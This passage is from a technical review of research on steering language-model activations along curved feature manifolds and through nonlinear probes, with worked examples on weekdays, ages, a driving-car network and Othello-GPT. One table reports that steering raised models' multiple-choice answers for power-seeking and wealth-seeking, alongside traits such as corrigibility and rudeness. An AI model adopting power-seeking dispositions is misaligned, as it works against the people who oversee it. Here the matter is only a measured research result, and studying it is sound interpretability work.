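| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

These totals are easier to interpret when converted to shares of probability. If a natural output lost a share m of its probability to a token that natural outputs never use, its distance from the behaviour manifold would be −½ log(1 − m). On weekdays, the average distance per point corresponds to a share of 1.4% for manifold steering and 3.7% for linear steering. On ages, the shares are 19% and 42%. Manifold steering therefore stays close to natural outputs on weekdays, but not on ages.

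A low energy is a good result only if the edit also moves the model to the target, passing through the values in between. A path that never left Monday would have an energy of zero, because every output along it would be natural. So would a path that stayed at Monday and then switched instantly to Thursday.

### Jumps between distant days

Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the output probabilities along each path over 16 prompts for each pair of answers, using all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays and 50 random pairs for each of the other tasks. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability moved steadily to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Linear steering, which follows a straight path, made probability jump between non-adjacent days, which they call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the model gave unrelated tokens more probability than any single answer. Goodfire's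 *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the same work, has an interactive version in which the straight path leads the model to predict tokens that aren't days.

A simple model of the last few layers shows how this can happen. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1 and each day's logit is 10 times the dot product of the edited point with that day's point. Suppose also that all other tokens together have the same weight as one token with a logit of 5. These other tokens get less than 1% of the probability anywhere on the circle. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, where the radius is 0.22, no day has a logit much above 2 and the other tokens get 89%. The output goes from Monday to something unrelated and then to Thursday, even though every step in the calculation except the softmax is linear.

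### Running the test backwards

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from behaviour to activations. They chose a path along the behaviour manifold, marked 20 target distributions on it, and searched for activations that would make the model produce them. They started from a straight line between the two centroids and adjusted ten control points to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets, changing only the first 32 principal components. They call the resulting route through activation space the pullback path.

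They then used R² to measure how closely the pullback path followed the fitted activation curve. An R² of 1 would mean the path lay exactly on the curve.

| Task | Pullback path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search used only the endpoints of the activation curve, and its starting point favoured a straight path, so the bend must have come from the model's response. Many activations can produce the same output, so the search could have matched the targets with activations off the curve.

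The score is lenient in other ways, though. It covers only the directions in which the fitted curve extends, so it leaves out anything the pullback path does outside them. It also compares each point with the nearest part of the curve, wherever on the curve that falls. Even by this measure, the pullback path for ages recovered less than half of the variation. Ten control points may be too few for a route that spans up to ninety years.

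### A learned grid and a car on a hill

Wurgaft and colleagues also extended the method from curves through familiar concepts to surfaces. They assigned unrelated nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a list of 2,048 nouns from a random walk on it. After a list this long, the model tends to predict nouns next to the current one on the grid, and its activations form a curved sheet that resembles the grid. Moving along one coordinate of a surface fitted to the sheet changed the row of the predicted noun but not its column, and moving along the other changed only the column. Linear steering again jumped between distant positions. The method also worked in a second experiment, which used a 9 × 9 cylinder.

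A natural second dimension appeared in Llama 3.1 70B for weekday sums with increasingly large numbers of days. The harder sums formed their own circles, which stacked into a rough cylinder. Steering around one of these circles kept the days in order, and the output was more uncertain on the circles for harder sums. A single curve fitted to all the sums would average away this extra uncertainty.

The second experiment adds steering along a straight path to Goodfire's test with the car in the valley. Steering along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly, but along the straight path between the same two positions, the predicted images blurred before the car jumped to its destination.

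The images are better evidence than the distances in this case. The model doesn't output probabilities for positions, so Wurgaft and colleagues calculated them from how close an activation is to each position's centroid. Their "behaviour" is therefore computed from the same activations and centroids as the activation curve. This makes a close match between the two curves, and the success of the reverse search, much less surprising than in the language model.

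### Three ways to measure length

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three kinds of path as shortest routes, each under a different definition of length. A metric G(h) sets the cost of a small step from the point h in each direction, and the length of a path π is

L(π) = ∫ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt

where π′(t) is the path's direction and speed at t. They propose three metrics:

- Flat: G = I. Every step costs its ordinary length, so the shortest route is a straight line.
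- Density: G = I / (αe^(−E(h)) + β). The term e^(−E(h)) is large where natural activations are common, so steps there are cheap. The constants α and β set the range of costs.
- Pullback: G = JᵀgJ + εI. The Jacobian J describes how a small change in the activation changes the output, and g measures that change on the behaviour manifold. The small constant ε gives some cost to steps that have no effect on the output.

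Under the flat metric, the straight line from Monday to Thursday on the ideal circle has length 1.95 and the arc has length 2.69, so the line is shorter. If the density term is 1 on the circle and 0 elsewhere, with α = 0.99 and β = 0.01, a step off the circle counts as ten times its ordinary length. The line's length then rises to about 19.5, while the arc's stays at 2.69.

The pullback metric favours the arc only because g applies to the behaviour manifold. If any output were allowed, the shortest route from full probability on "Monday" to full probability on "Thursday" would pass through a half-and-half mixture of the two. That route has a length of 1.11 in Hellinger units, compared with 3.33 for a route through full probability on "Tuesday" and then on "Wednesday". In the car experiment, removing the restriction to the behaviour manifold made the optimised path leave the activation curve.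 Output distances therefore lead back to the curve only if the definition of a natural output already includes the intermediate values.

These metrics are mainly a framework. In the language model experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues used the spline and the direct search, and didn't calculate shortest routes under the density or pullback metric.

### The path that would isolate the curve

The manifold path from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line misses both. These centroids are averages of activations that lead the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", so inserting them near the end of the network should produce fairly natural outputs. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of passing through the intermediate centroids from the effect of curving smoothly between them.

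A path made of straight segments, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, would test whether the spline's benefit comes only from visiting the right points. Its energy would be about the same as the spline's if so, and clearly higher if the smooth curve between the points also matters. Wurgaft and colleagues don't report such a path in their main results or appendix.

The segments would do nearly as well as the arc on the ideal circle. Their distance from the center would never fall below 0.90. In the simple model of the last layers, the other tokens' share would peak at 2.2%, compared with 0.9% on the arc and 89% on the direct line. Ages have 91 centroids in a row, so the segments and the spline would be even harder to tell apart.

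The orderly transitions don't require a circle. If each day had its own direction at right angles to the others, a path through the centroids in calendar order would still move the output from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. The direct line would pass through a mixture of Monday and Thursday, which would look like teleportation. The reverse test has the same weakness, because its targets include natural outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the activations that produce these would probably be near the centroids for those days.

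For weekdays and months, the order of the centroids around the loop is evidence for a circle, separate from the steering results. The steering results show that a route through natural activations gives more natural outputs than a shortcut, but they are much weaker evidence that the curve between the centroids has a special role.

The choice of layer further limits the conclusion. By layer 28 the model has already worked out the answer, and Feucht and colleagues found a circle of answers in Llama from layers 22 to 25. The edits test how the last few layers turn a finished answer into probabilities. They can't show that the model moved along the circle to reach that answer, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave editing intermediate quantities to future work. We also can't assume that the response is smooth at earlier layers, since Gupta and colleagues got a staircase-shaped response when they followed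 a curve at layer 2.

### Curved steering with fewer labels

The spline needs labelled answers and, for letters and ages, their order, but neither exists for a behaviour such as rudeness. Three other methods need less information. *Curveball Steering* uses only examples with and without a behaviour. Angular Steering (Hieu Vu and Tan Nguyen, 2025) rotates the activation. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), Oozeer, Raval and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and rebuilds them, to learn a metric from the model's outputs.

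| Method | What it needs | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Spline through centroids | An answer for each prompt, and an order or a loop | Everything outside 64 components |
| Curveball | Examples of two classes | Whatever its mapping fails to capture |
| Rotation | A plane and an angle | The activation's length and everything outside the plane |
| Riemannian autoencoder | A list of answer tokens and the model's output probabilities | Nothing, since it replaces the whole activation |

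Curveball uses kernel principal component analysis. Shivam Raval and colleagues compare activations x and y with the function (x·y + γ)ᵖ, where p is 2 or 3. For p = 2, this equals the dot product of two much longer vectors, which contain the original coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products. They find the principal components of these longer vectors and average each class in the space those components span. To steer, they move an activation in the direction from one class average to the other, then map the result back to activation space. A straight step in the component space can become a curved one in activation space. Mapping back is only approximate, so they also map the unedited activation into the component space and back, subtract this reconstruction from the original, and add the difference to the edited activation.

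They tested this on two small models, with multiple-choice questions for four behaviours and free text for four traits. The first four rows of the table show the rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The remaining rows show the rise in another language model's rating of the text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour or trait | Llama 3.2 1B: Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B: linear | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: linear |
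|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

In Llama, linear steering outperforms Curveball on four of the eight behaviours, and by a wide margin on rudeness and humour, although the abstract says that Curveball consistently outperforms linear steering. Curveball's largest gains are in Phi, where linear steering hardly affected the multiple-choice answers. This could mean that the behaviours are curved or that the linear edit was poorly tuned for that model. The scores also measure only how strongly the trait appears, not whether the text stayed coherent.

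The evidence that curvature explains the gains is weaker than it looks. Raval and colleagues train networks that compress activations into short codes and decode them again. They find the shortest path between two codes, measuring its length in the decoded activations, and divide that length by the straight-line distance between the codes. They treat ratios far from 1 as a sign of curvature, but a decoder that enlarged all distances tenfold would give a ratio of 10 even in a flat space.

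They also made artificial data on spheres, where Curveball ended at least as close to the target class as the linear method in 72.9% of settings and did best on the most curved spheres. The smallest sphere had a radius of 0.5, and the steering steps went up to 20, forty times that radius. Part of the linear method's failure there is overshoot, which a smaller step would fix.

Rotation prevents this kind of overshoot because it doesn't change an activation's length. Haim and McNamee's edits are some evidence that this can work late in the network, where changing only the direction of the last token's activation was enough. But a rotation turns the activation about the origin, and a feature's circle may be centred elsewhere. Suppose a circle of radius 1 lies in the plane of rotation, with its centre 3 units from the origin. Rotating its farthest point by 180° puts the activation 4 units from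 the origin on the other side, while the opposite point of the circle is 2 units from the origin on the original side. Turning the activation about the circle's own centre would reach the right point, but it would change the activation's length from 4 to 2, so in such a case no edit can both follow the circle and preserve the length.

Oozeer and colleagues train their encoder so that the distance between two compressed activations matches the Hellinger distance between the outputs they lead to. The encoder's Jacobian then replaces the model's own in the pullback metric, which cuts the compute per evaluation to roughly a thousandth. They start from a straight line with 50 steps and adjust the points between its ends until the path is as short as possible under this metric. The method doesn't require labeling prompts or specifying whether the answers form a loop or a line.

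The experiments used the same four tasks at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with many paraphrases of each question. The energies below aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the prompts and edits differ. The last two columns give the share of intermediate values that became the model's top answer somewhere along the path.

| Task | Energy: straight line | Energy: spline | Energy: autoencoder | Values visited: spline | Values visited: autoencoder |
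|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0085 | 37% | 63% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 82% | 50% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 59% | 28% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 95% | 14% |

The autoencoder has by far the most natural outputs on weekdays and the least natural on ages, where it also skips most of the years in between. Oozeer and colleagues mention undertrained encoders as one possible reason, but the training target may be enough to explain it. Two outputs with no overlap have a Hellinger distance of 1 whether the ages are 20 and 30 or 20 and 90, so the encoder gets almost no information about how far apart distant ages are. The shortest route between two such outputs is a direct mixture, with a length of 1.11. The autoencoder's paths for ages had an average length of 1.10 in the same units, compared with 8.1 for the spline's. The spline's paths have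 to be long because they visit nearly every age in turn, though Oozeer and colleagues interpret their length as overshooting.

The table's second and third columns are relevant to the missing comparison because the straight line and the spline change the same 64 components. Their energies are within about 12% of each other on every task, so bending the path made little difference. But this is weak evidence against the curve because both edits mostly failed to steer. On weekdays, a day was the model's top token at only 4–5% of the points along either path. One possible reason is that, with so many paraphrases, the part of the activation outside the 64 components still contained much information about the original prompt.

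The same problem affects the comparison with the autoencoder, which replaces the whole activation. At the end of its weekday paths, the target day was the top token for 76% of pairs, compared with 29% for the straight line and the spline. The shape of the path can't explain this gap, because all three methods end at the centroid for the same day. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder's advantage comes partly from how much of the activation each method replaces, and suggest running the straight line and the spline on the whole activation.

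That experiment would also help interpret their check on the encoder. For weekdays they calculated the pullback metric exactly, and the resulting path differed from the encoder's by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They take this to mean that the encoder has learned the right metric. But both searches began from the same straight line through the full activation space, so the two paths would also agree if neither had moved far from that line.

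## Whether points between the known values mean anything

A curve through the centroids for the seven days of the week also passes through points that don't correspond to any day. The point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday could represent midnight, uncertainty between the two days, or nothing. Gupta and colleagues define the "continuous manifold assumption" as the idea that points all along such a curve correspond to meaningful values of the feature. If this holds, some ordinary inputs should produce activations between those for the known values, and those activations should affect the output as an intermediate value would.

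### The case for a continuous ring

In the circles that Engels and colleagues found, the weekdays sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours. To see whether other phrases would fill the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B inputs such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the seven days. The early version of each day lay towards the previous day and the late version towards the next. They saw similar shifts with "morning" and "evening". But they only plotted the activations, so the result doesn't show that the model uses these shifts.

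The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues got by steering at layer 28 also fit a continuous ring.

Calendar order is weaker support, because seven separate words can form a ring too. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations*, show that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry governs the geometry of word-embedding models. We can see why with a 7 × 7 table in which the entry for days j and k is f(j − k), where f depends only on the size of the gap. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave gives the same wave back, rescaled:

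Σₖ f(j − k) cos(2πk/7) = λ cos(2πj/7), where λ = Σₘ f(m) cos(2πm/7)

The sine wave works the same way, with the same λ. If days co-occur less often as the gap between them grows, these two waves are the table's strongest patterns apart from a constant. A method that keeps only the strongest patterns will then place day k at the cosine and sine of 2πk/7, so the seven days lie on a circle. The table has seven rows, so it contains no information about a point halfway between two days.

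### Flat regions and sharp boundaries

To test whether the arcs between days behave like natural states, Gupta and colleagues relied on earlier work about how models respond to small edits. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word. Just after the first layer, they moved the activation on that word in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", which lead to quite different continuations. For this pair, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly even rate. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after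 longer training, and networks with random weights hardly had them.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built activations from the dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder and found that, unlike real activations, these had no plateaus around them. Low sensitivity to small edits could therefore be a sign that the model would produce an activation by itself.

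The staircase that Gupta and colleagues found at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B has the same form. To measure sensitivity at single points, they used the Jacobian J. A small edit δ at layer 2 changes the layer-28 activation by about Jδ. The Frobenius norm of J combines all its entries into one number:

‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²)

If δ has length ε and a random direction, the squared length of the change at layer 28 is ε²‖J‖²/4,096 on average, where 4,096 is the number of entries in the activation. ‖J‖ therefore measures typical sensitivity over all directions. To measure sensitivity in one direction, such as along the ring, we multiply J by a unit vector in that direction and take the length of the result.

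The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

| Model | All directions | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | A random direction off the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The contrast along the ring is large in Llama and Mistral, which explains the staircase. But a model has to change from Tuesday to Wednesday somewhere, so steep changes along the ring don't prove that the arcs are unnatural. The overall rise in sensitivity is more relevant, and it is 12% in Llama and 1% in GPT-2 XL. To judge whether 12% is a lot, we would need the same measurement at activations known to be unnatural.

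The weekday names in the vocabulary explain only part of the sevenfold pattern. When Gupta and colleagues removed those names from the output by setting their logits to minus infinity, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. The tokens whose logits followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and their vectors in the output layer were no closer to the weekday names' vectors than those of random tokens were. The pattern also grew stronger from layer to layer, so it develops inside the network and not only at the output.

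Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a natural state. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) lists several explanations for plateaus: the model may be correcting noise, it may have learned a general robustness, or it may be moving activations that are slightly off the manifold back onto it. The last explanation would still count against a continuous ring. If the ring were the manifold, the model would not need to correct movement along it, but the seven plateaus are clearest along the ring.

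The fitted curve could also be wrong between the days. Gupta and colleagues used a cubic spline, as Wurgaft and colleagues had, and a natural state between Tuesday and Wednesday might lie off the spline.

### Time of day

Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs whose activations might fall on the arcs between weekdays. They gave Llama sentences that combined a day with a clock time, covering 22 hours, and recorded the activation on the weekday token. The weekday plane contained only 0.2% of the variation between hours. Within the plane, early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen in Mistral. These shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

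They then tested whether moving around the ring changes the model's estimate of the time. They used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the predicted hour as the average of the hours the model might give next, weighted by their probabilities. If one step around the ring represented 24 hours, moving 30% of the way to Thursday should make the prediction about seven hours later. Moving up to halfway changed it by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute).

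An equally long step off the ring had a much larger effect. Its direction was the average difference between "late" and "early" phrases, with the part along the ring removed. Stepping one way made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier, and stepping the other way made it 1.1 hours later. A random step of the same length changed it by less than 0.03 hours. Gupta and colleagues had left out sentences for which the model already strongly favoured one hour, so the lack of effect on the ring can't be explained by the model's answer being fixed in advance. These results are good evidence that Llama represents the time of day somewhere other than on the weekday ring.

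### Uncertainty between two days

A point between two days might instead represent doubt about which one is right. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the wording in five steps, from always on the first day to always on the second, and used pairs of days that were one, two or three days apart. They recorded the layer-28 activation at the final full stop.

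When the uncertainty was between two days, the activations stayed close to the spoke of one of them and moved inwards along it. For days two apart, the mean radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, a drop of 23%, while the mean distance from the nearest spoke stayed at about a fifth of a day-step. When the wording favoured the other day, 76–95% of activations lay along that day's spoke. If uncertainty were a position on the ring, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would instead have put the activation near Tuesday's angle. An average of the Monday and Wednesday points would also have had Tuesday's angle, with a radius 38% smaller than theirs.

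Five other kinds of wording, including percentages, gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

This result is good evidence that the sentences don't fill the arcs, but weaker evidence that radius represents confidence. Attention heads may simply copy one of the two day names to the full stop, and copy it less strongly when the sentence is evenly balanced. Gupta and colleagues didn't edit the radius to see whether the model became less certain. Engels and colleagues did vary the radius in their grid of edits, but they recorded only the model's top answer, which doesn't show how certain it was.

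### Weekdays in ordinary text

Some other concept might still place activations between the days. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the weekday plane and projected the rest onto it. At first each day's activations looked widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days.

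They then made seven versions of each excerpt, differing only in the final day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This removes any shift that the preceding text causes in all seven days alike. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters. The subtraction would not have removed a rotation of the days towards their later neighbours, because a rotation moves each day in a different direction. The preceding text therefore mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it.

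However, every excerpt ended in the name of a single day, and Gupta and colleagues read the activation on that name. The name itself probably determines most of that activation, so the test could miss an intermediate state that appears on other tokens. They found that the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size on the tokens after the day name, which makes such a state harder to detect there.

### Why early and late edits disagree

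The staircase at layer 2 is consistent with the smooth transitions at layer 28. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* that plateaus in GPT-2 Large sharpen gradually as the number of layers between the edit and the measurement grows. The plateaus disappeared when they froze the output of the feed-forward layers at its average along the path, but freezing the attention layers made little difference.

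A simple model shows how a weak effect in each layer can add up. Let x be the position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), and suppose each layer pulls it slightly towards the nearer day:

x′ = x − 0.1 sin(2πx)/(2π)

A point that starts at 0.25 moves to 0.20 after three layers and to 0.02 after 26. Near the midpoint, small differences grow by a factor of 1.3 over three layers and by a factor of 12 over 26. An edit at layer 28 of Llama would produce a fairly smooth response because it has only three layers left to pass through. The same edit at layer 2, measured at layer 28, would produce a stepped one.

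The two experiments differ in what they edited as well as in depth. Wurgaft and colleagues edited the answer on the last token, while Gupta and colleagues edited the day that the text named. Gupta and colleagues repeated both edits on the same arithmetic questions, and again the output changed in steps when they edited the day token at layer 2 and smoothly when they edited the last token at layer 28. But steering the last token didn't work before layer 18, because the answer wasn't there yet, so they couldn't compare the same token at both depths.

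Edits to early layers are better evidence of whether the intermediate points mean anything. Near the output, moving an activation to a point between Tuesday and Wednesday can give both days high logits even if the model never uses such a point. After an early edit, many layers still compute with the new value, and in Llama and Mistral they mostly treat it as the nearest day.

### Quantities that vary finely

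Gupta and colleagues accept that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because they take only seven values, and they leave quantities such as colour to future work. Josh Engels and Eric Michaud, who worked on the earlier weekday study, and Thomas Fel, who worked on the manifold steering study, commented on a draft of the paper. None of them seems to have published a reply since it appeared in October 2026.

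Numbers offer a slightly better test. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix gave useful positions for numbers that they had withheld from the fit, so at least some points between the fitted values had the right meaning. But every withheld number was a whole number that had appeared in the model's training data. The formula doesn't give a definite position for 37.5. On the period-2 circle, the cosine term is zero at 37.5, halfway between its values for odd and even numbers. The sine term is zero at every whole number, so a fit to whole numbers can't determine the sine term's direction.

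A model can infer a mean of any value from an ordinary list of numbers. Sarfati and colleagues moved the mean along its arc while keeping the spread steady, which suggests that the points between their centroids are meaningful. But they made that edit in the final layer, where we would expect a smooth response anyway.

Release dates are a promising case for earlier edits. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, studied 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 in Llama 2 7B, with each date written as a decimal year. His method learns smooth functions of the date that a linear map can predict from the activation, and uses them to build a curve. Works from throughout a year help determine the curve's shape, because the method doesn't average the activations into one centroid per year. Steering along the curve moved the model's completions towards the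 chosen year. This is evidence that the curve affects behaviour, but completions that give only whole years can't show whether the model distinguishes March from October.

Images can vary more finely than words. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tested models that take both text and images, using sequences of 11 images that changed from yellow to red, from a line to a square, or from a standing man to a lying one. The intermediate images produced intermediate representations, which projected onto a straight line between the two concepts. This result wasn't guaranteed, because training on language could have forced the images into separate categories. But the test only measured representations, and some of the order could come directly from the images, since the orange ones, for example, were blends of yellow and red pixels.

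The most direct evidence that points between the known values mean something comes from the car in the valley. Wurgaft and colleagues collected activations from 100 simulated drives. The car's position varied continuously, so natural activations filled the curve between the centroids. The network output an image, which could show the car at any position, and steering along the curve moved the car smoothly. The network was small and trained only for this task, so we can't assume that a language model would behave the same way.

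A fair test in a language model would need a quantity whose intermediate values occur in ordinary inputs. For clock times, a researcher could withhold every time between 3:00 and 4:00, fit a curve to the rest, and check whether natural activations for 3:20 lie near the part of the curve that spans the gap. The researcher could then write the curve's point for 3:20 into an early layer and compare the result with that of an unedited prompt that says 3:20. The model would have to answer in minutes, because answers in whole hours would change in steps even if the underlying representation changed smoothly. Comparing this edit with equally large edits that move off the curve would show whether the curve itself matters. The same design would work for a colour between two named ones or a position between two cities, as long as the answer could also fall in between.

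Each minute in a clock time is written with its own digits, so a model could still learn a separate plateau for each of the sixty minutes, as it seems to have done for each of the seven days. Colours or positions in images would avoid this problem, because their intermediate values don't each need a word or number.

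## Editing activations through nonlinear probes and nonlinear maps

To edit along a curve or inside a subspace, researchers need to know roughly where the quantity lies in the activation. Sometimes they have only a nonlinear probe, a small neural network that can predict the quantity when no linear probe can. The probe doesn't give them a fixed direction to add, but they can still use it to edit the activation. They freeze the probe's weights and change the activation in small steps until the probe's prediction reaches the value they want.

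### Following a probe's gradient

Let p(x) be the probe's output for an activation x, and let y be the output we want. A loss L measures how far apart they are. Each step of the edit is

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), y)/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. This is the gradient descent that trains the probe, except that the activation changes instead of the weights. After the last step, the forward pass continues as usual.

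A common nonlinear probe has two layers, p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If y is 1 for the wanted class and 0 for the others, and L is the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

W₂ᵀ D W₁ᵀ (p(x) − y)

The matrix D keeps only the hidden units that are active at x. A linear probe, softmax(Wx), has the gradient Wᵀ(p(x) − y), which is always a combination of the same few weight vectors. With a hidden layer, the gradient's direction also depends on which units are active, so the same target value can move two activations in quite different directions, as editing a curved feature requires.

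Suppose a probe reads the angle on the weekday circle exactly. Its gradient points along the tangent, so very small steps follow the circle, but larger steps drift outwards. Moving from Monday to Thursday in 50 steps of equal angle ends at 1.08 times the original radius, while taking ten steps ends at 1.44 times.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used this method to test whether BERT uses grammatical structure. Their sentences had a blank and two possible structures, as in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." The blank takes "were" if she saw both falling, and "was" if only the dog fell. One kind of probe predicted the distance between each pair of words in the sentence's grammatical tree. They edited the activations at one layer until the probe's predictions matched one of the two trees, then ran the later layers on the edited activations to predict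 the missing word.

Each edit stopped when the probe's loss had not improved for 5,000 consecutive steps, though waiting for as few as 50 reportedly gave similar results. With a three-layer probe, editing activations toward the tree for "both" made plural verbs more likely, with statistically significant increases at layers including 6 to 14. Edits through a linear distance probe had a weaker effect. A probe for each word's depth in the tree was also accurate, but edits through it did not consistently change the verbs.

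### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known edits through a nonlinear probe were made to Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue lists of Othello moves such as "E3" (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and never received the rules or a picture of the board.

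The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised the games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. Two-layer probes did much better, with an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer. In a network with random weights, the probe's extra layer barely helped, which suggests that the probe wasn't computing the board from the moves by itself.

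Li and colleagues flipped the disc on one square by following the probe's gradient at the last token. They had to repeat the edit at several layers because later layers bring in information from earlier tokens, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the old colour reappeared in the probe's reading one layer after the first edit, and further edits were needed to keep it from returning. The best results came from starting at layer 4 and editing every layer up to the last. They suggest that edits to shallower layers do harm because the board isn't reliably represented there yet, while edits to only the deepest layers leave too little computation for the network to adjust its moves.

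The test used 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For an edited board with N legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the network's N most likely moves, plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without an edit. Each illegal move among the N displaces a legal one, so a board with any errors has at least two. The N moves were therefore all legal for at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones.

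The unreachable boards are a strict test because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network can't have learned their legal moves from a game that contained them. The edit must have changed something that the later layers combine with the rest of the board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a linear representation in the same network by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and these reached 99.6% accuracy. With black and white as the labels, linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost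 the same accuracy for linear probes with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

We can see why the labels matter by writing m = 1 for "mine" and m = −1 for "yours", and t = 1 when black is about to move and t = −1 when white is. The disc is black when m and t have the same sign, so its colour is the product mt. No linear function of m and t gives this product, but a probe with two hidden units can calculate it:

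mt = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

The nonlinear probe can therefore recover the colour from two features that are each linear.

Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted moves.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient through a nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
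|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which also supports the new labels. But the network doesn't rely only on the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does. Editing the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the network may combine several methods.

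A feature can look nonlinear because the researcher has chosen the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law, linearly.

Feucht and colleagues use this idea to edit phases in Llama 3.1 8B. Their probes are linear because the targets are the sine and cosine of the sum, although the sum is a nonlinear function of those two values. Choosing better variables doesn't remove the curve, however, because the sine and cosine of a weekday still have to change together, and no relabelling can turn a closed loop into a straight line without cutting it.

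### When an edit changes only the reading

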